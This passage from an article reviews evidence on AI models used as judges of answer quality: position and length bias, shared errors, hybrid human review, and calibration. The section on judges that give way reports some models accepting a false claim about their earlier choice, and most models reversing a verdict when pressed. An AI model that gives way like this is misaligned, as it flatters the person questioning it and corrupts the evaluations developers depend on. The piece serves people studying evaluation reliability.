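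A judge's position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the model favoured the second summary in 794 of the 908 cases where order affected its verdict. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed. Developers should therefore measure position bias on their own tasks.

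Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't restore the judge's full sensitivity to quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the loss for answers of similar quality:

measured sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. If it picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its measured sensitivity is only 36% of the true value. A developer could mistake this judge for one that can't tell good answers from bad. When the researchers included position in their model of the verdicts on MT-Bench, GPT-4 replaced an early Claude model in first place, which matched the human ranking.

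The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between answers and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is surprising, since even a fair judge should favour longer answers if they tend to be better. The researchers caution that they used only one set of instructions.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared 12 AI judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, this gap was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths were similar. Longer answers may also have contained more, so length alone may not explain the gap.

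*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested judges by adding clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information. The judges penalised obvious padding, which suggests that they reward the appearance of substance rather than length. People make a similar mistake with confident wording.

### Several judges, one mistake

Using several different models can turn one judge's shared error into random error only if the models make different mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was also wrong on 69% of the same comparisons. The majority vote of all five was slightly less accurate than the best single judge. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, and it differed from the human label.

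Some of these may be human errors, because one person labelled each comparison and another only reviewed it. But the judges' agreement doesn't prove they were right. In most of these cases, they chose one answer where the person saw a tie, which suggests a shared bias against ties. Most judges also favoured answers from their own model family, typically by 5 to 11 percentage points.

### Judges that give way

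Wu tested whether AI judges notice when someone misreports their choice, which most people in the human experiment failed to do. Each of 15 models chose between two answers and gave a reason. The next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to explain why.

Nine models almost always noticed the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could still read their original choice and reasons in the conversation, whereas people had to rely on memory. When the first reply contained only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still noticed almost every time.

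Wu also reported the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. If a developer questions a judge's verdicts and records the revised ones, the revisions may therefore reflect the developer's opinion. A judge that gives only one verdict isn't affected.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

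A developer can let an AI judge handle the easy pairs and pay people to rate the rest. One simple way to find pairs the judge is unsure about is to swap the order of the answers and check whether its verdict changes. In Norman and colleagues' data, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers.

Suppose an AI judge changes its verdict on 170 of 1,000 pairs and is right on 90% of the others. If three people rate each of those 170 pairs and their majority is right 84% of the time, about 890 of the 1,000 labels are correct, using 510 human ratings. Having one person rate each of the 1,000 pairs, with 75% accuracy, would take 1,000 ratings and produce 750 correct labels.

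The weakness is that 83 stable but wrong verdicts never reach a person, and training will reinforce these shared errors. A developer should therefore also send people a random sample of the pairs with stable verdicts. Changed verdicts aren't always a sign of difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on the harder test.

### Calibrating the judge

Another approach uses a small set of careful human ratings to correct the AI judge. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that corrects position bias and adjusts a judge to limited human preferences. It also cites several recent methods that combine many AI verdicts with a small human sample to estimate a win rate. The simplest version is

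corrected win rate = AI's win rate on all pairs + (human win rate − AI's win rate on the human-rated pairs)

Suppose an AI judge prefers a new model on 60% of 10,000 prompts. On a random 500 of them, the AI judge prefers the new model 59% of the time and careful raters prefer it 52% of the time. Subtracting this 7-point gap from the AI judge's 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

The savings in human ratings depend on how often the AI and the raters agree. At 90% agreement, the 500 human ratings give about as precise an estimate as 1,170 would without the AI. At 80%, they are equivalent to only about 600. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with experts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding those the experts called ties. On a task like that, the human sample mainly helps by removing the AI's bias, and the savings are modest.

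A developer can also put a few human-rated examples in the judge's instructions. In Calderon and colleagues' 2025 study, four examples raised the share of raters that GPT-4o mini beat from 0% to 77% on a dataset of summaries, but made little difference on MT-Bench. Omar and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found no overall improvement, with a pass rate of 35% with examples and 37% without.

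Correcting for an AI judge's known biases also has limits. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that correction helped biased but otherwise competent judges find the best answers, but made little difference for the strongest models, which were already accurate.

### Human ratings that come from AI

All of these checks assume that the human ratings come from people. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for secretly using AI. One contractor said this happened "all the time", and another admitted to it. Internal rules barred reviewers of the contractors' work from using AI detectors, on the grounds that they were unreliable. Reviewers instead looked for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work.

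The report doesn't show how many ratings came from AI. Many of the signs of AI use apply to written work, and a rater who only clicks on the better answer leaves less evidence. If a fifth of the "human" labels secretly came from the AI judge being tested, and that judge really agreed with people 70% of the time, its measured agreement would be 76%.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Hidden test pairs with known answers could catch this, but they wouldn't catch a rater who copies a competent AI.

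### What people are still needed for

Amin and colleagues make one of the strongest cases for AI judges, but they still want people to audit the judges regularly and to speak for small or closely knit groups that models represent poorly. Calderon and colleagues support replacing raters where a model passes their test, but the test requires new human ratings for each task.

Others are more cautious. Wu warns against treating AI judges as a straightforward replacement for people. Mikhailov and colleagues consider human evaluation crucial when automated verdicts inform decisions that affect large audiences. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training, told Cox that its experts' judgement is essential to further progress in AI, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

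Some reasons to ask people rather than an AI have little to do with accuracy. Amin and colleagues accept that when the stakes are high, the people affected may need to judge for themselves, even if an AI could predict their average answer better than a small sample of them would.
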